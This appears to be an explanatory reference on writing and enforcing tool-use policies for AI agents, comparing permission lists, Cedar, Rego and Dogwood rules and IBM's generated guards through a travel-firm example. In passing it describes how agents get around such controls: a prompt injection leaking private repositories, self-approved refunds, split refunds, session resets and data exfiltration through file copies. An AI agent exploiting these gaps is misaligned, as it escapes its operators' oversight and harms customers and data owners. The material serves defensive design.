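# Governing what AI agents may do with tools: how policies are written, shared and enforced, and why behaviour departs from them

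## What a tool-use policy governs, and the four places it can go wrong

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools to pursue a goal. A tool is any operation that other software will run on request, such as a database search, a payment or an outgoing email. Organisations that use agents set a tool-use policy, which is a set of rules for which tools an agent may use, which data it may read and which actions must wait for a person's approval. Vendors and deploying firms both shape this policy. A vendor supplies the model, the agent, the platform it runs on or the tools it calls, while a deploying firm uses the agent in its own business and sets its permissions.

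Limits on who may do what are much older than AI. Banks cap what a clerk can pay out, and operating systems stop one user from opening another's files. Such limits are harder to apply to AI agents because a language model chooses each action as it works, so nobody can list the actions in advance. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) reports tasks that took from a handful of steps to thousands, and the same agent may take different steps when it repeats a task.

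### From request to action

A language model by itself only produces output. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, part of the Claude developer documentation, the model writes a structured request that names an operation and gives its arguments, and other software runs the operation and returns the result to the conversation. Each such request is a tool call.

The example used throughout is an invented travel firm whose customer-service agent has three tools: `look_up_booking`, `issue_refund` and `send_email`. The firm's rule is "Refunds above 200 euros need a supervisor's approval, and booking details go only to the customer."

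A customer writes that her trip fell through and asks for her money back. The host, the program the firm runs around the model, sends the model her message with descriptions of the three tools. The model replies with a call to `look_up_booking` and a booking number. The host queries the database, adds the record to the conversation and sends the conversation back to the model. The model now has the price and replies with a call to `issue_refund` for 180 euros, which the host pays. One more round produces the confirmation email. The model then returns plain text with no tool call, and the loop ends. OpenAI's *Function calling*, the equivalent guide for its models, describes the same loop in five steps and lists refunds for a lost order among its sample tools.

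The pause between the request and the action matters to policy writers because it lets the host inspect a call and refuse to run it. This makes the host an enforcement point, a place in the system where a tool call can be stopped before it takes effect. Not every tool allows this. Anthropic runs some tools, including web search and code execution, on its own servers, and a firm's application usually learns of those calls only after they have finished. The firm can choose whether to switch on such a tool, but it mostly cannot vet individual calls.

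The host can also take some choices away from the model. OpenAI advises developers not to make the model fill in arguments that the software already has, and gives the example of a refund function with no parameters, where ordinary code supplies the order number. If the travel firm's host took the booking number from the customer's login, no message could get the agent to refund somebody else's trip.

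### What the Model Context Protocol adds

A firm with three tools can connect them by hand, but larger collections mostly come through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that lets agents discover and call tools offered by other software. Anthropic introduced MCP in November 2024. Its main developer kits were being downloaded close to half a billion times a month, according to the protocol's July 2026 release post (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

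The standard has three roles: host, client and server. The host is the application that contains the model. It runs a separate client for each connection to a server, and servers offer tools. A client sends a `tools/list` request to get each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and a schema for the arguments. It sends a `tools/call` request to run a tool. The model chooses tools based on their descriptions, and Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) point out in *MCP-38*, a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, that the protocol does not validate this text. Whoever writes a tool's description therefore has some influence over what the agent does.

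The Model Context Protocol standard divides responsibility for rules unevenly between servers and hosts. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) requires servers to implement access controls and allows them to show callers different tools depending on their authorization. It recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to deny a call, so a product can conform to the standard without ever asking anyone for approval. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) makes the host responsible for enforcing security policy and consent. It also keeps the full conversation with the host, on the principle that a server should not be able to read it. This is good for privacy, but it also means that the travel firm's email server receives a message and an address with no record of which bookings the agent has just been reading.

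### Where a firm can put a rule

The travel firm could write its rule down in at least six places, and they differ a great deal in what they can stop.

A staff policy binds employees and a contract binds other companies, but neither stops a tool call. Both affect who is held responsible for a loss afterwards, and a rule often begins as a staff policy. Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues (2014), in *Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations*, a handbook from the US standards agency NIST, call such text natural language policy and warn that it may be too ambiguous to encode directly.

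The system prompt, a standing instruction that the host gives the model before the conversation, is closer to the point where the agent acts. OpenAI recommends using it to describe when to use each tool and when not to. Its weakness, which Microsoft noted when announcing a common format for agent controls called the Agent Control Specification, is that the model receives it in the same stream as user messages, retrieved documents and possibly an attacker's words. Kaptein and colleagues similarly conclude that an instruction makes a bad action less likely, but no mechanism stops the action if the model proposes it anyway.

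Permission settings block tool calls, usually through an allowlist, which lists the tools an agent may use and excludes all others. OpenAI's interface has a setting that restricts the model to a subset of its tools, and *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of research and products, finds similar allow and deny lists in several agent products. An allowlist can remove `issue_refund` altogether, but it can't express a rule that applies only to refunds above 200 euros.

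For that, the firm needs policy code, meaning rules that a program evaluates when the agent calls a tool. This program, called a policy engine, takes a proposed action and its context and returns a decision such as allow, ask or deny. The refund half of the travel firm's rule is a single comparison. The half about booking details is much harder, because the program would have to recognise a booking detail in the text of an email.

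Credentials are the lowest layer. They are the keys and tokens the tools use to reach the firm's databases and payment systems. An agent may act with a user's authority or have its own identity. If its credential does not permit moving money, no failure in the prompt, the settings or the code will produce a refund with that credential.

A file's name is a poor guide to which of these layers it belongs to. The agent software OpenClaw, for example, has a feature called Policy, with a file in which an administrator writes requirements. According to OpenClaw's *Policy* documentation, the feature compares the requirements with the current settings and reports differences, but does not enforce the requirements on tool calls.

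### Least privilege, roles and attributes

Security engineers' standard principle for limiting credentials is least privilege, which means that an actor should hold only the permissions its task needs. NIST's glossary entry for *least privilege* applies the principle to users and to programs acting for them.

Practice falls well short of this even without agents. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, cite an analysis of 447,000 automated workflows on the code-hosting site GitHub, of which 99.8% had more permissions than they needed. Their main example is a GitHub coding assistant. With one common type of access token, it can use about 40 tools, including 16 that can write, in every repository its user can access. To summarise the open issues in one repository, it needs only two tools, both read-only. Attackers can exploit the excess permissions.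 In one reported attack, instructions planted in a public repository steered an agent into reading its user's private repositories and publishing them. A token restricted to reading one repository would have prevented that. But the user's next task might be to fix a failing build, which needs write access, and the one after that might need another repository, so a token that covers all of the agent's tasks gives it more access than it needs for nearly any one of them.

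There are two common ways to write permissions. Under role-based access control, an administrator gives each user or program a role with a fixed set of permissions. Under attribute-based access control, a program decides each request by testing attributes of the requester, the thing requested and the circumstances against a written rule. In Hu and colleagues' hospital example, nurse practitioners in cardiology may view the records of heart patients. A new nurse gets access as soon as the right attributes are on file, with no change to the rule.

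At the travel firm, a role either includes `issue_refund` or it does not. To express the 200-euro limit, the firm would have to split the tool or add a second role, and firms that keep doing this end up with what Hu and colleagues call "role explosion". An attribute-based rule can depend on the amount and on whether a supervisor's approval is on file.

### Four things that ought to agree

Suppose the travel firm has done all this and something still goes wrong. The fault is easier to find if we separate four things that people tend to lump together as "the policy".

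The required policy is what the organisation would want allowed or forbidden in each situation, whether or not anyone has written it down. The specified policy is the set of rules written in prose or code. The enforced policy is what the running system actually allows, asks about or blocks. The agent's behaviour consists of the tool calls it proposes and those it could have proposed but did not. Any disagreement among these four is a policy gap.

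| Pair | How the two can disagree at the travel firm |
|---|---|
| Required and specified | Hotels need the guest's name and arrival date. The written rule lets booking details go only to the customer. |
| Required and enforced | The firm wants a supervisor to see any trip on which it pays back more than 200 euros. The check looks at one call at a time, so two refunds of 150 euros on the same trip go through. |
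| Required and behaviour | A hotel asks who is arriving on Friday. The agent keeps to the written rule and declines, and the guest finds no room. |
| Specified and enforced | The written rule restricts booking details, but nobody has built a check on `send_email`. Any message to any address goes out. |
| Specified and behaviour | The agent proposes a refund of 250 euros without seeking approval. |
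| Enforced and behaviour | The system would let a 90-euro refund through. The agent tells the customer that a supervisor has to approve it. |

The division into four is an arrangement made for this reference, not an established scheme, though parts of it have a pedigree. Bishop, Engle and colleagues (2008), in *We Have Met the Enemy and He Is Us*, analysed threats from company insiders by means of a hierarchy of policy layers and the discrepancies between them. The terms "required policy", "specified policy" and "policy gap" come from Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyBank*, who treat a policy as a function that takes a situation σ and an action a and returns "permit" or "deny". With S for the specified policy and R for the required one, their gap is the set of cases on which the two differ:

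Gap(S, R) = {(σ, a) : S(σ, a) ≠ R(σ, a)}

Their definition covers only the first row of the table. It also lacks a third answer, "ask a supervisor", which the travel firm's rule needs.

Choi and colleagues use the gap to distinguish two failures that look alike to a customer. In the first, the agent breaks the written rule because it planned badly or missed a clause. In the second, it follows the written rule, but the rule is wrong. In their example, an airline means to compensate anyone whose flight is delayed, but its written policy offers compensation only to passengers who complain of a delay and want to change or cancel the flight. An agent that follows the text will deny compensation to a passenger who only wants to report the delay, and making it follow the text more closely won't fix this.

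Stricter enforcement can make this second failure worse. Choi and colleagues observe that tools for enforcing policies on agents treat the written policy as complete and correct. If the travel firm put a strict gate on `send_email`, it would close the gap in the fourth row of the table, but it would also prevent any hotel from receiving a guest's name.

Not every gap does visible harm. The missing check on `send_email` does no harm as long as the agent writes only to the right people, and the 250-euro proposal does none if the host blocks it. A month without incidents is therefore weak evidence about what the system would stop. The fifth row also includes authorization drift, in which an agent exceeds its authority during a task without an attacker prompting it.

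### Why ordinary access control falls short

Two customers of the travel firm share a surname, and one of them asks about her hotel. The agent opens the wrong booking, then the right one, and sends her an email that includes the other family's address and travel dates. Each call passes on its own, because the agent may look up bookings and email customers. The violation is that the email discloses details the agent had read earlier in someone else's booking.

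Ordinary access control checks whether a credential may reach a resource, but not whether the call is still acceptable given what the agent has already read and done. In Microsoft's example, a token for the chat service Slack is harmless when the agent posts a meeting summary, but the same token becomes risky once the agent has opened a confidential document.

Kaptein and colleagues formalise the difference. They define a policy as a function π(A, P, s, Σ) that returns the probability that the next step breaks a rule. A is the agent's identity, P the path of steps so far, s the proposed step with its arguments, and Σ a record shared across all the firm's agents. Access control is the special case that ignores the path, the arguments and the shared record, and returns 0 if the type of step is on A's list of permitted types and 1 if it is not. *ActPlane* (2026), which describes a system for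 enforcing agent policies in the operating system, likewise holds that many policies concern the order of events or the flow of data, which checks on tool calls cannot detect.

The formal argument is sound for allowlists and simple roles, but it is conceptual, with no experiment behind it, and it slightly understates what access control can do. Attribute-based rules, as Hu and colleagues define them, can use any attribute that somebody supplies, and "has read another customer's booking in this conversation" could be one. The information for such a rule is usually missing, because somebody has to record what the agent has read and pass that record to the place where the decision is made. The travel firm's two rules differ in whether the information they need is available. The payment system can add up earlier refunds on a trip from its own ledger and catch the second 150 euros without help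 from the host, but the email server has no comparable record.

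## Forms a rule can take: instructions, permission lists, policy code and rules about history

The travel firm's rule is that refunds above 200 euros need a supervisor's approval and booking details go only to the customer. The firm can write this as an instruction in the prompt, an entry in a permission list, code in a policy language or a rule about the history of calls. None of these forms both expresses the whole rule and enforces it.

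### An instruction in the prompt

Instructions can express the widest range of rules. The firm can paste its sentence into the system prompt, add that hotels may have a guest's name and arrival date, and expect a capable model to apply the exception sensibly. But "refunds above 200 euros" could mean a single payment or everything the firm pays back on one trip. A clerk who noticed the ambiguity would ask which was meant, while a model may pick one reading today and the other tomorrow. *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, a post on AWS's security blog, also objects to natural-language rules because they are ambiguous.

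Kaptein and colleagues make the more basic objection that a prompt is not a policy. They define a policy as something that evaluates a proposed step, and no part of the system evaluates a step against a prompt.

### A permission list

A permission list sorts tools under three headings: allow, ask and deny. In the format of Microsoft's *Tool Access Policies*, the documentation for a cloud-operations agent called Azure SRE Agent, the travel firm's list would look like this:

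```
"allow": ["look_up_booking", "send_email"],
"ask":   ["issue_refund"],
"deny":  []
```

Anyone at the firm can read this list, and it includes the answer "ask", which the rule needs. But it is far too coarse because it matches only tool names. A supervisor has to approve even a five-euro refund, and the agent can use `send_email` to write to any address.

Some formats can also match a call's arguments. Azure SRE Agent does so only for tools that run commands. The format Docker documents for its agents can name an argument, as in `write_file:path=/home/user/important/*`. But these patterns compare text, and the firm's limit requires comparing numbers. A pattern like `issue_refund:amount=2*` would match refunds of 2, 20 and 2,000 euros. For decisions that depend on arguments or context, Microsoft recommends hooks, which are scripts or model-based judges that run before the list is checked.

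The effect of an "ask" entry also depends on the agent's permission mode, a setting for how much it may do unattended. In Azure SRE Agent, a call that matches an ask rule waits for a person in Review mode but is approved automatically in Autonomous mode. The travel firm's list would look the same in both modes, so an auditor who reads only the list can't tell whether refunds wait for a supervisor.

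### A rule in a policy language

Cedar is an open-source language for authorization rules, developed by AWS. Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, AWS's platform for running agents, puts a gateway between the agent and its tools and checks each call there against the firm's rules. In a sample from AWS, which happens to use a refund tool, the gateway turns a call into a request with four parts. The principal is the user named in the login token, the action is the tool, the resource is the gateway, and the context holds the arguments, such as an amount of 450. With AgentCore's long names shortened, the travel firm's limit is:

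```
permit (principal, action == Action::"issue_refund", resource)
when { context.input.amount <= 200 };
```

A refund of 180 euros matches and goes through. A refund of 250 euros matches no permit, and Cedar denies anything that no rule permits. (The firm would do better to count in cents, because Cedar has no floating-point numbers.)

Cedar returns only "allow" or "deny", which makes "need a supervisor's approval" harder to write. If a policy permitted larger refunds whenever an extra `approved` argument to `issue_refund` was true, the agent could approve its own refunds, because the model fills in the arguments. In an example about discounts in an AWS post, the customer's tier comes from the login token, which the model can't alter, while the order quantity comes from the model. Another example in the same post forbids refunds more than 90 days after the order date, but takes that date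 from the call's arguments, so the rule can allow a refund on an older order if the model supplies the wrong date.

The email half of the firm's rule has a Cedar version too, provided that the customer's address is in her login token:

```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"send_email", resource)
unless { principal.hasTag("email") &&
         principal.getTag("email") == context.input.to };
```

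A rule that forbids all email to anyone but the customer does not need to recognise booking details, but it also stops the agent from emailing hotels. It would not have stopped the email that sent the customer another family's address and travel dates, because it restricts only who receives an email.

Rego, the language of the general-purpose engine Open Policy Agent, is a common alternative. A Rego rule can return any value, so the firm can have its third answer:

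```
default decision := "deny"
decision := "allow" if { input.tool == "issue_refund"; input.amount <= 200 }
decision := "ask"   if { input.tool == "issue_refund"; input.amount > 200 }
```

The surrounding software still has to act on "ask", and it may not support that result. For example, Microsoft's *Agent OS Policy Engine* (2026), a draft specification for software that checks agents' actions, accepts both Rego and Cedar as back ends but requires either one to return a yes or no.

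### When two rules disagree

Administrators, teams and users can often all add rules, so eventually two rules will match the same call. For example, a travel firm's customer wants 250 euros back. The firm's administrator has put `issue_refund` under "ask", but a colleague with a long queue has put it under "allow" for this one conversation.

Azure SRE Agent checks deny rules, then allow rules, then ask rules. No deny rule covers the refund, but the colleague's allow rule does, so the agent issues it without approval, even in Review mode. Microsoft intends this, so that users can skip approval for tools they have already checked. Any user can add an allow rule to a conversation and so bypass an administrator's ask rule. Only administrators can write deny rules, and a user's allow rule can't override them. A hook that returns "allow" can, but only administrators can create hooks, and the system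 logs every override.

Cedar has no "ask", so the firm has to translate the same dispute before running it there. The colleague's rule becomes a permit for all refunds, and the administrator's becomes a forbid for refunds above 200 euros. In Cedar, any matching forbid overrides every permit, whatever the order of the rules, so the gateway refuses the 250 euro refund. The gateway would still refuse if somebody deleted both rules, because Cedar denies a request when no rule matches, according to AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*.

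Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has the same three headings as Azure SRE Agent but checks "ask" before "allow". Anthropic says a specific rule does not take precedence over a broader one. According to its guide for developers who build on Claude Code, the deny and ask rules still apply when a hook's answer is "allow".

| System | How it settles the conflict | The 250-euro refund |
|---|---|---|
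| Azure SRE Agent | Deny, then allow, then ask | Goes out at once |
| Docker's agent format | Deny, then allow, then ask | Goes out at once |
| Claude Code | Deny, then ask, then allow | Waits for a person |
| Cedar in AgentCore | Any forbid overrides every permit | Fails |

Agent OS lets the firm choose how to resolve conflicts between rules. For example, a rule for one agent might allow refunds with priority 50, while a company-wide rule with priority 10 denies refunds above 200 euros. A refund of 250 euros would be denied under the "deny overrides" strategy but allowed under the other three, which favour any allow rule, the rule with the highest priority or the rule with the most specific scope. The default is the highest priority, so a firm that keeps it would pay the refund.

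The Agent OS draft is inconsistent about whether a deny rule always blocks an action. In one passage, a deny from any source blocks the action, but in another the engine sorts rules by priority and stops at the first match. A team's file can't replace a company-wide deny rule of the same name, but the engine keeps rules with new names. Under the second passage, a team could therefore add an allow rule with a new name and a higher priority, and the engine would never reach the deny.

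Defaults also matter when a rule contains a mistake. In Agent OS, a condition about a missing field counts as false, and the default action is to allow. If the firm's rule denies refunds when `amount` exceeds 200 but the tool names that field `refund_amount`, the rule never applies and every refund passes. Under the specification, the engine denies an action when it hits an error, but it doesn't treat a missing field as an error. AgentCore guards against this mistake by checking each Cedar rule against a list of the tools' real parameters.

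Letting denials win is the safer choice for money and private data, but a mistake in one rule can then block actions that another rule was meant to allow. In one of AWS's examples, a rule permits refunds under 100 dollars for gold customers and another forbids refunds under 500 dollars for gold and platinum customers. Whoever wrote the second rule probably meant "over", but as written it blocks every refund the first rule permits, so gold customers get no refunds.

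### Two refunds of 150 euros

All the rules so far check one call at a time, so two refunds of 150 euros on the same trip both pass the 200-euro limit, and the customer gets 300 euros without a supervisor's approval. If the limit were 100 euros, the agent could still refund the same amount in three calls. Cedar can't prevent this, because it gives the same answer to the same request regardless of what came before.

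AWS released a language for such cases, Dogwood, in August 2026. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) describes its main addition, a second kind of condition that tests the record of earlier calls. Firms now write their AgentCore rules in Dogwood, according to AWS's *Policy authoring guide*, and every valid Cedar rule remains valid. A limit per trip, adapted from the budget example in AWS's *Authoring temporal policies*, looks like this:

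```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"issue_refund", resource)
when temporal {
  exists (paid: Long).
    (sum x for (x: Long), (t: Timepoint).
      where (formerly within 24h (
        Action::"issue_refund"::request{
          eventResource: resource,
          input.booking: context.input.booking,
          input.amount: x } && tp(t)))) == paid
    && paid > 200
};
```

The rule adds up all refund requests on the same booking over the past 24 hours, including the current one. At the first refund the sum is 150, so the forbid does not apply. At the second it is 300, and the gateway blocks the call.

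A history rule can also require the approval. AWS's *Temporal policies* includes an example rule that permits a sale of shares only if an approval tool returned "true" within the past hour for the same stock and number of shares. The travel firm could add a tool that asks a supervisor about a refund and returns the answer. The model can't write that answer because it is the tool's output. The firm would also have to add an exception for approved refunds to the forbid rule above, since a forbid overrides any permit. Each approval should cover only one refund, because otherwise a single "yes" would allow identical refunds for the next hour. AWS gives a pattern for single-use approvals.

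The rule matches `request`, but Dogwood can also match `response`, the event that AgentCore records when a tool finishes successfully. InfoQ reports AWS's example of three transfers of 2,000 dollars that arrive together under a cap of 5,000. A rule that sums responses finds none yet and allows all three, while a rule that sums requests denies the third. If the travel firm's rule matched responses, it would allow two simultaneous refunds of 150 euros for the same reason. However, a rule that sums requests still counts an authorised refund that the payment system rejects, so the agent's second attempt looks like a second refund.

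The more serious limit is that AgentCore keeps a separate history for each session, and the software that calls the gateway supplies the session's identifier. A customer who gets 150 euros on Monday and writes again that evening may well be in a new session, where the total starts from zero. AWS warns that a caller who controls the identifier can reset a count this way, and that such a rule is not a security control against a determined caller. Conditions also cannot look back more than 24 hours, whereas the firm's payment ledger covers earlier payments and all sessions.

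For the email half, a history rule could forbid `send_email` whenever the agent has opened a booking that belongs to someone other than the recipient. That would have stopped the email containing the other family's travel dates. It would also stop every later email to that customer in the session, even a plain confirmation of her own hotel, because the history records what the agent read, not what it wrote in the message.

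### A policy as a function of the path

Kaptein and colleagues' formula, in which a policy is a function π(A, P, s, Σ), covers all of these cases. A is the agent, P its path so far, s the proposed step and Σ the record shared across agents. If s is a refund of x euros on booking b, and paid(P, b) is the total that earlier steps refunded on b, the travel firm's limit becomes:

π(A, P, s, Σ) = 1 if paid(P, b) + x > 200 and P contains no approval of s; otherwise 0

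At the first refund, paid(P, b) is 0 and the function returns 0. At the second, paid(P, b) is 150, the sum is 300 and the function returns 1. The formula also shows why sessions cause a problem. AgentCore's history supplies P only for the current session, so the rule could account for the Monday refund, which was made in another session, only through Σ.

In Kaptein and colleagues' design, the engine keeps a few running values for each task, such as a total, a count of steps or a note that somebody gave approval, so it doesn't need to reread the whole path at every step. They also require the policy function to be deterministic, so that an auditor who feeds in the same path and shared record gets the same score. A second language model therefore can't serve as the policy function, although its verdict can be one of the steps on the path.

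Scores between 0 and 1 stand for the probability of a violation, and the engine combines the scores of n rules into one:

v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂) … (1 − πₙ)

The engine allows the step if v is low and blocks it if v is high. If v is in between, the engine can pause the agent and ask a person. The firm sets these thresholds so that the agents complete as much useful work as possible while the expected number of violating tasks stays under a limit. The aim includes useful work because the engine could otherwise stay under the limit by blocking everything.

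When the rules are combined, a step may fail even if no single rule returns a high probability of violation. For example, ten rules that each return 0.1 give a v of about 0.65. Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge this and say that tools for managing it do not yet exist. The product is also correct only if the rules' violations are independent. If ten rules all react to the same external email, they are close to being one rule, and the true probability might be nearer to 0.1.

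They also assume that the scores match real violation rates. The working system they describe is a product of Kyvvu, where two of them work, and its scores are only ratings of severity. That system also updates its shared record with a delay, and may miss violations when many agents act at once, much like the simultaneous transfers in Dogwood. They assume that agents don't plan around the rules, for instance by splitting a refund to stay under a threshold, and call this assumption fragile. Finally, they assume that every relevant action reaches the engine as a separate step, but when an agent writes a script and runs it, that counts as one step, whatever the script does.

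### One data rule in three languages

That last assumption fails for any agent with a command line. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a simple rule. An agent may read a company's sensitive inventory, `servers.csv`, and may upload a harmless `report.txt` to GitHub, but the inventory must not leave the company. The agent uploads the report, copies the inventory over it, and uploads `report.txt` again. The two upload commands are identical, but a correct policy allows the first and blocks the second, because the file now contains the inventory.

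OpenShell, NVIDIA's software for confining agents, grants access to folders and network addresses. A policy that lets the agent read the inventory, write the report and post to GitHub also lets it post a report containing inventory data, because OpenShell can't refer to where an upload's contents came from. The Cedar version permits uploads of `report.txt` and forbids uploads from the folder that holds the inventory. It also allows the upload whether or not the report contains inventory data, because the file has the same name either way.

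Dogwood can distinguish the two uploads if the agent copies files through a dedicated tool, because the history then records the source and destination of each copy. The rule forbids uploading a file that received a copy of the inventory in the past 24 hours. But if the agent copies the inventory to a temporary file and then copies that file to the report, the rule doesn't match, and the firm needs a second rule for chains of two copies. Dogwood has no recursion, so each chain length needs its own rule. With m different actions that can copy data, covering chains of up to k copies takes m + m² + … + mᵏ patterns. For three actions and up to three copies, that is 39 patterns, and they still miss a chain of four copies.

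The rule works less well when the agent has a general shell tool. The history then contains only command lines, and a Dogwood condition can match a past command only by its exact text or by a wildcard that stands for the whole command. A rule that names `cp data/servers.csv scratch/report.txt` word for word would miss `cat data/servers.csv > scratch/report.txt`, which has the same effect. The firm could instead forbid uploading any file written after the agent read the inventory. That would catch chains of any length, but it would also block a status report that the agent copied from a public template.

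AWS narrows the gap with Strands Box, a confined shell that records which files each command reads and writes. A rule can then treat a command that read one file and wrote another as a copy. The shell records this only for commands it implements itself, which do not include `tar`, a command that bundles files into an archive.

Sistla and colleagues' own language attaches a sensitivity label to each file and passes it on with every copy, so one rule covers chains of any length. The tracking is approximate because their system infers copies from the operating system's record of what a program did. If a script reads one file and writes another, the system assumes that data flowed between them. A search through all folders can count as reading a secret file that the agent never looked at. Sistla and colleagues were presenting a rival to Dogwood and chose an example that suits their language,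 but readers can check the rules line by line, and the gaps follow from what each language can refer to.

Lists of command patterns have the same weakness. Azure SRE Agent's documentation suggests `bash(az * delete *)` to deny deletions, and notes that the pattern does not cover the tool that runs Python, so the same deletion from a Python script needs another rule. Slides on agent permissions from UT Austin describe a similar gap for file paths, where a name inside the permitted folder leads to an object outside it. In both cases the rule matches text, but the harm comes from what the computer does with that text. A rule broad enough to stop the harmful commands also blocks harmless ones. The travel firm avoids most of this problem by giving its agent three narrow tools. If it added a shell, a script could call the payment system without using `issue_refund`.

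### What expressive power costs

Cedar has no loops or memory by design, so software can translate a set of Cedar rules into logical formulas and prove things about them before anyone relies on them. For example, AWS's analysis tool finds a refund rule that can never apply because it requires a customer to be both gold and platinum. The tool also compares versions of a rule. In one example, a rule refuses bulk discounts on limited-edition products, and an editor limits the rule to orders over 200 units. The tool reports that the new version is more permissive, even though the added condition makes it look stricter. An order for 73 limited-edition items used to be refused the discount and now gets it.

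Rules about history can't be analysed this way, and InfoQ gives this as AWS's reason for making Dogwood a separate language. They are also harder to read. AWS says that an auditor with no technical background can understand a Cedar rule, and this is true of the one-line refund limit. Few auditors would understand the rule that sums refunds per trip, though Dogwood has a shorthand, `sum_within`, for running totals.

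History rules are also harder to maintain. Somebody has to keep a trustworthy log of every call, with reliable timestamps and a plan for the sensitive data that accumulates in it. AgentCore accepts at most 25 such rules per engine. When a firm adds or changes one, AWS ends the sessions that depend on the old rules, and new sessions start with an empty history. If the firm changes its refund rule at midday, a customer who received 150 euros that morning could get another 150 that afternoon.

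*Tether* is evidence that a policy language can handle history and still allow proofs. Sistla and colleagues wrote their language inside Lean, a proof-checking language, and proved properties that hold for action sequences of any length, such as that secret data never reaches an outside host. The proofs assume that the system has inferred the agent's actions correctly. Better languages have not made it much easier to work out what the rules should be. The *Tether* policy has 24 rules plus long lists of paths and exceptions, and Sistla and colleagues refined it over repeated rounds with the help of a language model. They mention that the security community took around five years to develop practical policies for SELinux, a much older access-control system for Linux.

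Most organisations may need less than this. Kaptein and colleagues expect the large majority of useful rules to be simple tests, such as whether an approval has occurred or a count has passed a limit, and suggest that compliance staff fill in templates instead of writing code. This is their judgement and is not based on a survey of real policies. It fits the travel firm, which can keep each part of its rule in the simplest form that works. The 200-euro limit is one line of Cedar. The total per trip belongs in the payment system, because its ledger covers every session. The approval needs a short history rule. The exception for hotels is harder, but the firm could add a tool, `notify_hotel`, that takes a booking number and sends that booking's hotel a name and an arrival date. The agent would then have no reason to write to hotels itself, so the strict rule on `send_email` could stay.

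## Turning company policy into rules a machine can apply

The travel firm's rule is one sentence, but many company policies are long documents that lawyers and managers wrote for human employees. To turn such a document into checks on tool calls, somebody has to find the rules, match each one to a tool and its arguments, identify the facts the rule depends on, write the check and have a person review it. Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues automated most of these steps in *Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows*, a 2025 paper from IBM Research.

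### IBM's method

IBM's method has two phases. The first runs once, before the firm deploys the agent, and turns the policy document into guards, Python functions that each protect one tool. In the second, a guard runs whenever the agent tries to call the tool that guard protects. If the guard finds a violation, it blocks the call and reports to the agent which rule the call broke.

At the start of the first phase, a language model receives the policy document and the list of tools. For each tool, it extracts the rules that apply and records the passages they came from. It then rereads the document for rules it missed, splits compound rules and merges duplicates. For example, tau-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers under a written policy, includes a fictional airline. Customers may cancel within 24 hours of booking, or if the airline cancelled the flight. Otherwise,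 they can cancel an economy ticket only if they have travel insurance. The agent must also get the customer's explicit confirmation before cancelling. The model should attach all these rules to the `cancel_reservation` tool.

Next, the model checks whether a guard could obtain the facts each rule needs. A guard can get facts from the arguments of the call, the conversation so far and read-only tools such as a database lookup. The booking time and the insurance are in the database, and the confirmation is in the conversation. If a rule needs a fact that none of these sources can supply, the model archives the rule with an explanation for the reviewer. The travel firm's rule on supervisor approval would be archived unless the firm had a tool that recorded approvals. The agent may also lack such facts. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) describes actions that look normal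 and that the user wants, but that break company policy because of facts unavailable to the agent, such as who a recipient is.

The model then writes example requests that comply with each rule and others that violate it. Software turns these examples into tests, and a model rewrites the guard until the guard passes them all or the attempts run out. Because the examples come from the model's own reading of the policy, a misreading can end up in both the code and the tests, and the code will still pass.

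That makes the human review important, although it is optional in the paper. The reviewer can edit the rules and examples and see which parts of the document no rule covers. IBM later released the method as a library called ToolGuard. Its documentation, PyPI's *Policy adherence code generation for guarding AI agent tools*, puts more emphasis on the review. ToolGuard separates rule extraction from code generation so that a person can review the rules before any code is generated.

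The reviewer will have errors to correct in the model's mapping. Zwerdling and colleagues mapped the airline's policy to its 14 tools by hand and compared the models' mappings with their own. Of the passages GPT-4o picked, 88% were right, but it found only 77% of those it should have. A missing rule is harder for a reviewer to spot than a wrong one. Adding irrelevant policy text lowered the combined accuracy score from 0.80 to as low as 0.65. On average, guards built from the automatic mapping passed 75% of a set of hand-written tests, compared with 82% for guards built from the human mapping.

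### Results on the airline tasks

Zwerdling and colleagues tested the guards on the 22 of tau-bench's 50 airline tasks in which the customer asks for something the policy forbids. The benchmark's main score, pass^k, is the chance that an agent succeeds at a task in all k attempts. The guards raised pass^1 from 45% to 68.5% and pass^10 from 22.7% to 50%. Showing the agent the policy again before each action raised pass^10 only to 27.3%.

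This early result was encouraging, but every customer in the test asked for something forbidden, so a guard that blocked too much would do little harm to the score. In *PolicyGuard*, Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) reran IBM's guards with newer models on all 50 airline tasks of tau²-bench, the benchmark's successor. Pass^4, the share of tasks handled correctly in all four attempts, rose from 46% to 52% for GPT 5.4, but fell from 72% to 58% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 48% to 44% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Sonnet 4.6 already had a pass^4 of 96% on the forbidden requests, so the guards could add little there. On the 26 tasks where the agent had to change something, Sonnet's pass^4 fell from 50% to 19%.

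Kang and colleagues were testing a rival method, in which a second language model reads the conversation before each change. They attribute the overblocking partly to the guards' inability to see the conversation, although IBM's paper lists the conversation as one of the guards' inputs. The released library seems to support their account, since guards in its documentation's examples receive the tool's name, the arguments and a way to call other tools, but not the conversation. This is a serious limitation on the airline tasks, where Kang and colleagues estimate that about two thirds of the policy's requirements concern procedure, such as getting the customer's consent or looking something up first.

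The benchmark can also miss procedural violations because it mainly checks the final state of the database. *PolicyGuide* (2026) used IBM's guards to check for such violations and found that, in successful airline runs, an unguarded agent made 25.4% of its changes without a lookup that the policy required.

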